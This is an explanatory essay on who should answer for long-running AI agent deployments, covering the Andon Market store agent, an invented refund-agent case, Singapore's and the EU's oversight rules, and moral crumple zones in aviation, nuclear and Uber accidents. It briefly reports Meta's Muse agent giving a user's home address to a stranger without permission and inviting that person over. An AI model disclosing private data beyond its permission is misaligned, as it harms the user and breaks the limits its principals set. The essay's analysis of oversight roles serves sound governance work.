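# Accountable human roles in long-running AI deployments: how to assign them without creating scapegoats

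## Long-running AI deployments and what it means to answer for one

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, towards a goal someone gave it. In a long-running deployment, an organisation keeps an agent running for days to months, and the agent takes many actions that no person reviews individually. The developer builds the AI system and the deployer puts it to use. Many deployers also create an accountable role, which means they name someone in advance to answer for the deployment. People dispute how much that person can fairly answer for, largely because the person did not take the actions and never saw most of them.

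The simpler way to use AI is one output at a time, as when a lawyer asks a chatbot to draft a letter, then corrects and sends it. The lawyer reads the letter before it goes out, so if it is wrong, it is reasonable to ask the lawyer why it was sent. In a long-running deployment, most actions take effect without that review. An agent may make a payment before anyone checks it, if anyone checks at all. Errors also accumulate, since an agent that misapplies a rule on Monday will probably misapply it again on Tuesday. The agent may also change over the weeks, because its memory gains or loses entries or the developer changes the underlying model, so even careful testing before launch may not show how it behaves now.

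### Agents at work in 2026

AI assistants are moving from separate tasks to continuous engagements that can last months or years (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, 2025). Consumers can now buy such agents. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and works towards its user's goals around the clock (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can both access a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026).

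OpenAI requires a Dot to get the user's approval before it buys anything. This is an approval checkpoint, where an agent must wait for a human's consent before continuing. Checkpoints help only with the kinds of action that somebody anticipated, and many harmful actions don't resemble purchases. For example, TechSpot reports that Muse gave a user's home address to a person on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited that person over.

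The product can also change while a customer is using it. At launch, Dots ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that in November OpenAI began routing different tasks to different models that need less computing power. A customer who set up a Dot in September could therefore have had a different system by December without changing any settings.

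The usual measure of what agents can do is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the newest models can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a human expert about a full working week. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error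 in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how hard a task is, so a horizon of a working week doesn't mean an agent can safely run alone for a week. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR also counts a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many long-running deployments are like this. Each order or refund is a short job, well within a current model's abilities, and the deployment is long only because nobody switches it off. The important measure for these deployments is how often the agent goes wrong over thousands of repetitions, and a 50% horizon is little help in estimating that. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would take many more tasks to measure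 accurately.

At Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, an AI agent has a job closer to a manager's. The AI safety startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from 13 days in, reports that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, from ordering tinned seafood to changing the staff rota.

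In August 2026 the shop dismissed a worker. Time covered the dismissal under the headline *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), which leaves out much of the human involvement. Claude is the family of Anthropic models on which Luna runs. Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a formal warning and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The worker then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but the handbook was no longer in its memory, and it took no further action until people at Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways with the worker. According to Stan, people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

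So humans looked closely at this decision and at very few others. Andon Labs said that its managers step in only when Luna decides something illegal or unethical, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which drew on Time's reporting. Meanwhile, the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200. The lab's chief executive attributed the losses to lenient management and a lack of business intuition, failings that this rule would not cover.

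### Answerability, blame and liability

Being "accountable" for a deployment can mean several things. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what happened, whether or not one was at fault. Blame is the judgement that a person did wrong, or failed to do what they could and should have done, and it tends to bring reproach, a stalled career or a lost job. Liability is exposure to legal consequences such as damages, fines or criminal penalties.

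Suppose a furniture shop's driver hits a parked car while texting on a delivery round. The driver is to blame. The car's owner will probably send the bill to the shop, because under vicarious liability an employer is liable for wrongs its workers commit in the course of their work, even when it did nothing wrong itself. The delivery manager, who wasn't there, has to explain to the directors how the shop trains its drivers, what its rule on phones is and why the rule failed. The manager has to do this even if they turn out to bear no blame and owe nothing.

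Some writers link these notions more closely. Lange and colleagues, who discuss how AI agents should respond to users who behave badly, treat accountability as evaluating people and imposing sanctions on them, and they hold that nobody can be accountable for a violation without being responsible for it. By that definition, the delivery manager is not accountable at all. The looser notion of answerability lets an organisation demand an explanation at once, before anyone has settled whose fault the failure was. But colleagues, journalists and courts may then assume that the person who agreed to explain the failure also caused it, making that person a scapegoat, someone blamed beyond their real share in causing a failure or their power to prevent it.

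### Why the AI system cannot be liable, and why one person is hard to find

The agent itself cannot be held responsible in law, because no major legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. It cannot own money, make a contract in its own right or appear as a defendant. The statement in Luna's post, "If this store fails, it's my failure", therefore has no legal effect. Andon Labs provided the $100,000 and signed the lease. It is also the formal employer of the staff, who have guaranteed pay and full legal protections, as Fortune (2026) reported. If the dismissed worker sued, the claim would be against the lab.

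Companies are already legal persons, so a legislature could give AI systems the same standing and require each to carry a fund or insurance from which to pay. But a developer or deployer would have to provide the money, and would have good reason to provide only the legal minimum and treat that sum as the limit of its own liability. Punishing an AI system would work no better, because a fine is meant to change the payer's conduct, and only people at the developer or deployer can retrain an agent or switch it off. It is also unclear what a court would be punishing. In August, The Star named Claude Opus 4.8 as the model behind Luna, and Stan named Claude Sonnet 4.6. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows Luna's screen in the shop with the name of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

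An agent can still produce an account of what it did, and investigators should want one. But the agent isn't answerable in the full sense, because it has nothing at stake if the account is poor. The account may also be incomplete, as it would have been if someone had asked Luna about its attendance policy while the handbook was missing from its memory.

That leaves the many people involved. One team trains the model and another updates it. At the deployer, a manager decides which job to hand to the agent, engineers connect it to the payment system, someone writes the policy it must follow, and an overseer looks at some of the results. An overseer is a person whose task is to watch an AI system, review its actions or stop it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many contributors the problem of many hands. Several contributions may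 each be necessary for a failure, with none sufficient alone. Each contributor may also have been only slightly careless, or not careless at all, whereas a negligence claim usually has to show that a particular party fell below a reasonable standard of care.

Knowledge is also divided between the developer and the deployer. The developer knows that the model has changed but has never read the deployer's policies, and the deployer may not know what changed. Each can truthfully say that the other knew something it didn't. As a result, nobody may answer for a failure, or everyone may blame the person whose name happens to be most closely linked to it.

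### The refund case

An invented case shows these difficulties together. A retailer buys an agent from a vendor to decide refund requests, 400 a day, seven days a week. The retailer names an owner for the agent, who checks 20 of the decisions each day and signs a record of the check. Nothing goes wrong for two months. In week 9 the vendor updates the model, and from week 10 onwards 1% of the agent's decisions break the retailer's policy. The finance department is the first to notice, at the start of week 17. By then the agent has made 19,600 decisions in 49 days, 196 of them wrong, and the owner has signed the record every day.

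At a 1% error rate, four refunds out of 400 are wrong each day, and on most days a random sample of 20 would include none of them. But the owner checked 980 decisions over the whole period. If the samples were random, about ten of those decisions were wrong refunds, spread over about nine days. The signatures do not show whether the owner passed them in haste or could not tell that they were wrong.

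On paper, the owner is accountable, because the owner's name is on all 49 checks. But the owner did not update the model, and reading all 400 decisions a day would have left little time for other work. The vendor changed the model and may never have seen the refund policy. Somebody at the retailer chose 20 checks a day, and somebody left finance as the only other place where the error could be noticed. Who should explain the 196 refunds, who deserves blame for them, and who should bear the cost?

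Some argue that the named owner should answer for the agent's failures, because failures without a named owner soon become nobody's responsibility. Critics expect that owner to become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who absorbs blame for an automated system over which they had little control. Others would make the retailer, the vendor or both liable, because they profit from the agent and have the means to prevent its errors and pay for them. Another proposal is to hold people accountable for how they set the system up, including how much of its work anyone checks and what happens when the model changes, rather than for each refund the agent pays.

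## The case for naming an accountable person

Management guidance on AI agents now commonly tells organisations to name a human owner before an agent makes decisions of any consequence, as SmarterArticles (2026), a technology blog, notes in *The Moral Crumple Zone*. The advice often comes without much argument. In its strongest form, the argument would run like this:

1. When an agent does harm, somebody has to explain what happened, and somebody has to face a sanction that gives them reason to prevent a repeat. The agent can do neither.
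2. When many people share a responsibility, often none of them takes it up.
3. People who know in advance that they will have to answer for a deployment look for trouble earlier and act on it sooner.
4. Anyone the agent harms needs a person to turn to.
5. So an organisation should name one person, before the agent starts work, to answer for it.

The agent cannot answer for its actions, but that alone is not enough reason to name an accountable person, because the company can still pay a fine and appear in court. The case for naming a person as well rests on the claims about shared responsibility, early action and the needs of those harmed.

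### Testing the premises

People assign responsibility to AI agents even though an agent cannot be held accountable. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts how the software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human staff, then withdrew some of their "rights" after a backlash. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers in which presenting the AI as an employee led managers to find 18% fewer errors. Individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points, while the accountability that managers attributed to the AI rose by 8.

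A related danger, according to an essay on AIhub, is that investigators accept "autonomous behaviour" as the explanation for a failure and look no further, even though people chose the agent's objectives and the limits on what it could do. For example, if an agent deletes a company's live systems, somebody gave it permission to delete things.

A recruiting case from ESMT Berlin, a business school, shows how people can each disclaim responsibility too. An agent processed 2,000 applications and shortlisted 30, and six months later an audit found that it had systematically filtered out applicants over 50. The recruiter pointed to the shortlist. The data team said nobody had programmed the bias, and the head of human resources said they had only authorised agents to speed up recruitment. Each answer may well be true, but none explains why nobody checked the ages of the shortlisted applicants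 for six months.

In a classic 1968 experiment on shared responsibility, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom as another participant seemed to have a seizure. Before the voice cut off, 85% of the students who believed that only they could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening. But these students were strangers with no assigned tasks, whereas an employer could make the recruiter responsible for checking who is on the shortlist and the data team responsible for testing the agent for bias. The evidence therefore supports clearly dividing duties at least as much as it supports naming one person. Naming one person might even make the problem worse, because everyone else can assume that person is dealing with it.

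The claim that answerable people act earlier matters most, because earlier action could prevent failures, not just improve the inquiry afterwards. It is also the least certain claim. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experimental research in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people think harder mainly when they learn of it before making up their minds, they don't know which answer their audience prefers, and the audience cares more about how they decided than about the result. People who know the preferred answer tend to supply it, so a retailer that wants a signed record every evening will probably get one.

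Working with AI may weaken the effect further. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on how using AI may change people's sense of their own agency and responsibility. Kropp and colleagues' findings about managers were consistent with that concern, but the study varied how the AI was presented, not whether anyone had to answer for it. None of this research compares deployments that have a named owner with deployments that have none. A named person plausibly acts sooner when they can see the trouble and have the power to do something about it. The owner in the refund case knew their name was on the record and still signed it on all 49 days.

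People who are harmed need more than someone to talk to. SmarterArticles describes interviews by Christine P. Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, some of whom had to explain an AI's decisions, such as refusing a loan, to customers. One finance worker said that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark", so that worker could not tell customers much. One person may also be unable to meet the needs of everyone who turns to them. A customer wrongly refused a refund needs someone who can open the case and pay, while the retailer's directors need someone who can explain why the fault lasted seven weeks.

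MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* urges leaders to build shared narratives instead of looking for a culprit. Its example is the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, after which people asked whether the safety driver, the engineers, the company's leaders or the regulators should be held responsible. This is a good objection to naming someone to take the blame, but a weaker objection to naming someone to give an account of the incident, because a shared narrative also needs somebody to collect the logs, question the vendor and write down what happened.

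### Singapore's division of duties

Singapore has turned the general advice into detailed, voluntary guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA starts from the premise that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

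IMDA suggests dividing the work within the organisation among four groups. Leaders, from board members to department heads, set the goals, decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access, and establish how staff escalate problems. Product teams design the agent, test it before launch, monitor it afterwards and teach people to use it. Security teams set the baseline protections and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses. Users take the required training, follow the usage policies and report faults promptly.

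This is a sensible answer to the recruiting case, where each group could blame another. But none of the four groups has to answer for the agent as a whole. IMDA comes closest to assigning that role when it advises organisations to give every agent a unique identity and tie it, for accountability, to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A company could follow that advice without naming any individual. If it chose a supervising agent, one AI system would answer for another, which defeats the purpose unless a person is accountable for both.

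IMDA tells organisations that buy agents from outside to set out each party's obligations in the contract, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. It warns that these agents can be hard to observe and control. The retailer in the refund case had this problem because the vendor could change the model without the retailer noticing.

IMDA also recommends approval checkpoints for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and for any others that users specify, such as purchases above a certain amount. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. If no approver can be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

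IMDA's list of irreversible actions includes payments. Read strictly, that would require a person to approve every refund before the agent pays it. Elsewhere, IMDA describes a looser arrangement in which the agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. It concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale", so it adds automated monitoring, as well as audits of whether the human overseers are still effective.

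An IMDA case study describes how Dayos, an automation firm, decided where human involvement was worth the time. It scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A refund agent fits awkwardly into this scheme because each refund is small, like a password reset, but harder to reverse.

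Among the cases, PwC Singapore's comes closest to naming an accountable person. The firm uses three coordinated agents to draft research and analysis for internal reports. A use case owner confirms that the application serves a legitimate business need, and this owner remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, and a development team called the AI Factory builds the application, monitors it for model changes and manages updates. The staff who use a draft check its accuracy and approve it before anyone relies on it.

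The AI Factory watches for model changes, but nobody at the retailer did. PwC's owner also has an easier job than most owners of long-running agents, because a professional reads each draft before it is used. At the retailer, 380 of each day's 400 refund decisions take effect without anyone reading them, and giving the agent's owner PwC's job title would not change that.

### What the EU AI Act requires

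The EU's AI Act requires part of this for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies mainly to the developer, which the Act calls the provider, and requires it to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and override it or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

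Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor how the system operates and tell the developer about certain risks and serious incidents.

Article 26's requirement that overseers have authority matters most for avoiding scapegoats. A company does not comply if it assigns oversight to a junior employee who is not allowed to stop the system, even if that employee signs the records carefully. Article 26 also does not make the overseer answerable for everything the system does. The deployer keeps the duty to choose and equip the overseer. Other regimes, such as the UK's rules for senior managers in finance, attach duties to named individuals.

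The duties cover only some agents and do not apply yet. Software that filters job applications is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the recruiting agent would fall under both articles. An ordinary refund agent probably would not. The duties for the listed uses were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028.

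### The MIT Sloan and BCG panel

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG asked their panel of AI experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that of the 29 who responded, 55% agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 10% were neutral, and 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed. Simon Chesterman, a panellist from the National University of Singapore, argued that a system can run on its own without being morally or legally autonomous, and that talk of agents "deciding" helps firms and governments escape responsibility.

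Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that governance does not necessarily fail when it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management said organisations should not treat agents that way for high-stakes decisions, but that it may be fine in other contexts. Her view is close to what Dayos does with password resets. We can infer little from the vote about support for naming an accountable person, because people who would let an agent decide alone may still want a named human to answer for the results, while some who reject autonomous agents may want only the company to answer.

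One recommendation in the article by Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe is "Name a human accountable for every decision." They reason that regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible and will not accept "the AI agent" as an answer. Their next recommendation, "Govern the system, not the agent," spreads responsibility over the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who decided what it would be used for.

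How far naming a person for every decision conflicts with shared responsibility depends on what the naming involves. If a person has to consider each decision, the retailer needs people to read 400 refund requests a day and loses most of the benefit of buying an agent. If one standing name covers all the decisions, naming takes almost no effort, but the named person may know almost nothing about any given refund. This second arrangement is compatible with shared responsibility as long as the named person owes an explanation and the developer and managers answer for their own contributions. But the stated reason for naming someone is that courts and regulators need a person to hold responsible, which encourages them to look no further than that person. As SmarterArticles points out, naming someone is also much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility. An organisation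 that intends to do both may name someone and never build the system.

### Four roles that proposals often merge

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word, "owner" or "overseer", for people with quite different jobs.

| Role | What the person decides | When they act |
|---|---|---|
| Authoriser | Whether an agent may do this work at all, and within what limits | Before launch and at each renewal |
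| Owner | How the agent works, including its instructions, permissions, tests and checks | Before launch and whenever something changes |
| Approver | Whether one particular action goes ahead | Just before that action |
| Monitor | Whether the agent is behaving normally, and whether to raise the alarm or pause it | While the agent runs, mostly after its actions |

Published advice often combines these four jobs. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* separates accountability for deploying an agent from accountability for configuring it, but expects the two to merge where agents lead the work. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* reports a call in Harvard Business Review for dedicated roles to supervise agents as if they were employees. Someone who manages employees does some of each job, so the comparison makes it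 unclear which ones the new supervisor can do. In a small firm, one person may reasonably hold several of these jobs, but needs the powers that go with each.

The authoriser is usually an executive. According to World Economic Forum (2026) guidance for boards, the main risk lies in how they set the limits on what they delegate, and the authoriser makes that decision. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's collection, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential before each monthly payroll run. The credential fixes which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and the hardware blocks anything outside those terms. If an executive at the retailer had renewed the refund agent's authority every month, at least one renewal would have fallen within the seven bad weeks and given that executive an occasion to ask what had changed. A ceiling on total refunds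 would have helped less, because four wrong decisions a day among 400 barely change the total. The executive could not have spotted those decisions, but if the retailer signed a vendor contract that let the model change without notice, the executive should be able to explain why.

An owner in the full sense could have caught the fault before it reached a customer. The owner could have kept 300 past requests with known correct answers and run them through the updated model in week 9. If the model got 1% of such requests wrong at random, the test would have had about a 95% chance of showing at least one error. The owner would have needed to know about the update and have the authority to withhold the new model from customers until it passed.

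One person could not have approved every refund, because 400 requests at two minutes each take more than 13 hours. If only the 20 largest refunds each day had gone to the approver, and errors were spread evenly across the amounts, about ten of the 196 wrong decisions would have come up for approval. The approver could have stopped those ten before any money left, which nobody else in the table does for individual refunds, but could not fairly be held accountable for the rest.

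Even the ten might have got through. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes people who approve a decision after an AI has ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default. If the refund agent misreads the policy and writes the approver's summary, the summary will probably present the refund as within policy. The approver therefore needs to see the customer's original request and the policy at least some of the time.

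A monitor who checks 20 decisions a day at random has the same workload as that approver. The monitor usually sees a refund too late to prevent it, but the random sample gives evidence about all 400 decisions, including the small ones. At a 1% error rate, the monitor would see the first wrong decision after five or six days on average, when the agent would have made about 22. A monitor who recognised the error and could pause the agent would have prevented most of the 196.

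In practice, the retailer's "owner" checked 20 decisions a day. It is fair to ask that person why about ten wrong decisions in the sample passed without comment. It would be unfair to ask them why nobody tested the new model in week 9, unless the retailer had told them the model had changed and given them the power to test it.

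## The case that a named overseer absorbs the blame

After a failure like the retailer's, colleagues and journalists may well ask the owner about week 9 anyway, because the owner's name is on all 49 records and few people know who agreed the vendor contract. Critics think this tends to happen whenever an organisation puts one person next to an automated system. The best-known version of their argument comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who took her term "moral crumple zone" from car design. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology.

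She argues that operators remain responsible even as they lose control. A machine takes over most of the moment-to-moment work, and designers, managers and regulators settle much of the rest before the operator arrives. For decades, a US aviation regulation has made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even as autopilots came to do most of the flying. When something goes wrong, the operator has usually done or failed to do something, and that is easier to see than a design decision from years earlier. If the explanation stops there, the technology looks sound, and the people who designed it or chose how to use it have less to explain.

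Elish writes about public perceptions of fault, mainly in the United States, not legal liability, though she expects perceptions to influence official reports and the law. She does not oppose automation, and she notes that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer overall.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The plant shut itself down as designed and backup pumps started. But two days earlier, someone had left valves closed after a routine test, so the backup water could not get through, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed, which let cooling water drain away.

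The operators had to interpret all this amid a mass of alarms. No gauge directly measured how much cooling water remained. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the pumps that could have cooled the core. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor. Elish points out that managers kept the reactor running while the pipe caused trouble for weeks, and that workers had instructions to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The operators made serious mistakes, partly because their instruments misled them.

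Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot then disconnected, and the pilots lost the automatic protections that normally prevent a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, which made the plane stall.

The cockpit's design made this mistake hard to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

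French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of factors, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback they got from the aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Elish cites a CNN story that mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

Flight 447 also shows how a technical standard can help determine who gets blamed. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot had not failed, which left only the pilots to blame. Yet two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots mostly monitor the systems and get little practice at flying by hand.

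Elish's evidence about public blame consists of a few headlines, news stories and a documentary about two accidents that are famous partly because people argued about them. It can't show how often operators take more than their share of the blame. Official investigators looked beyond the operators in both accidents, but the cases show that a simpler story blaming the operators can persist after experts have published a more complicated one.

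### Blame without a plan to blame

Managers who know that a design fault caused an accident but dismiss the operator to protect the product are deliberately making the operator a scapegoat. A moral crumple zone can shift blame onto an operator without anyone intending it. The regulators who wrote the autopilot standard, for example, were presumably trying to define a working autopilot, not to get pilots blamed. Elish therefore treats "moral crumple zone" as more than another term for a scapegoat.

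An independent investigator might expose a dishonest manager, but even an honest investigator who applied the certification standard to Air France Flight 447 would have found nothing wrong with the autopilot. Protecting pilots would therefore require a different standard.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A technician who quickly typed an incorrect series of commands could trigger a software error, after which the machine released radiation while indicating that it had not. A New York Times headline attributed a fatal dose to a "Computer Mistake". Elish suggests several reasons why the technicians avoided blame. The public learned of the accidents slowly, after months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians could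 not see the malfunction, and the machine had plainly failed to do what its designers intended.

By these standards, the owner of the refund agent is only partly protected from blame. The fault came to light slowly and would interest few newspapers, so the retailer has time to investigate properly. But unlike the Therac technicians, the owner had about ten of the wrong decisions on screen and signed off on them. Those signatures are evidence of a human lapse, while the decision to let the vendor update the model without a test may have left no record.

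### The Uber crash in Tempe

The operators in Elish's main cases were trying to do their jobs. The Uber crash is a harder test of her theory because the human was neglecting the task. On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

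The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
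| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a curve, which puts Herzberg where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez begins to steer left |
| Impact | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The system tracked Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds but never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her past positions each time, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms, and had also designed the system not to brake hard if that could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The Volvo had its own collision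 warning and automatic braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that these might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Vasquez had a television show streaming on her personal phone throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of the time looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

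In 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the failure of the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency (people's tendency to monitor a system less closely when it usually works) as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

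Uber's own safety practices were badly flawed. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record how the system performed. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. When they did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking Uber's rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

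According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), Uber also received a direct warning five days before the crash, when Robbie Miller, an operations manager in its self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers. He urged them to put a second operator back in every car and said that a much smaller fleet would be less likely to have an accident. A former trainer told Wired that his colleagues had been "very uneasy" about the change to one operator. Uber told the magazine that cost had played no part in the change.

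### Who faced charges

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. This fits Elish's suggestion that crumple zones form immediately after a publicised accident. The NTSB published its preliminary account of the software failures two months later.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", without giving reasons. She returned the case for a further decision on charges and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The letter came eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's safety culture.

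Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Her lawyers said that Uber should share the blame and asked for six months of unsupervised probation, while the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on three years of supervised probation from 28 July 2023 and left open the amount of any restitution.

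The two sides never agreed on what Vasquez had been looking at. She had told NTSB investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its logs recorded no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, what she was doing was work-related, but she still wasn't watching the road.

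### How much of the blame was misplaced

Marc Green, a human factors specialist, thinks the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis. The agency wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, but it named Vasquez as the probable cause, which Green finds inexplicable. He argues in *Death By Uber 4* that driving the same route 72 times without incident made a loss of vigilance inevitable.

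This argument is strong when applied to drifting attention, which nobody can prevent by trying harder, but weaker as a defence of Vasquez. She knew the rule against phones, could have left the show off, and had a clear view and a working brake pedal. Her lapse lasted far longer than a moment, so some blame was fair. But operators were likely to give in to the temptation to use their phones once Uber had left them alone in the cars and stopped checking on them, and its managers had evidence of this from 18 cases.

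Uber's failures don't reduce Vasquez's blame, because blame is not a fixed sum to be divided between them. If two lifeguards both leave the beach and a swimmer drowns, each is as much to blame as if the other had never had the job. The clearest injustice in Tempe is that nobody at Uber faced a comparable public reckoning for removing the second operator or switching off the Volvo's braking, though the company did settle with members of Herzberg's family. None of this proves that anyone at Uber committed a crime, but the criminal case examined the one decision-maker with the least power over how Uber ran its tests.

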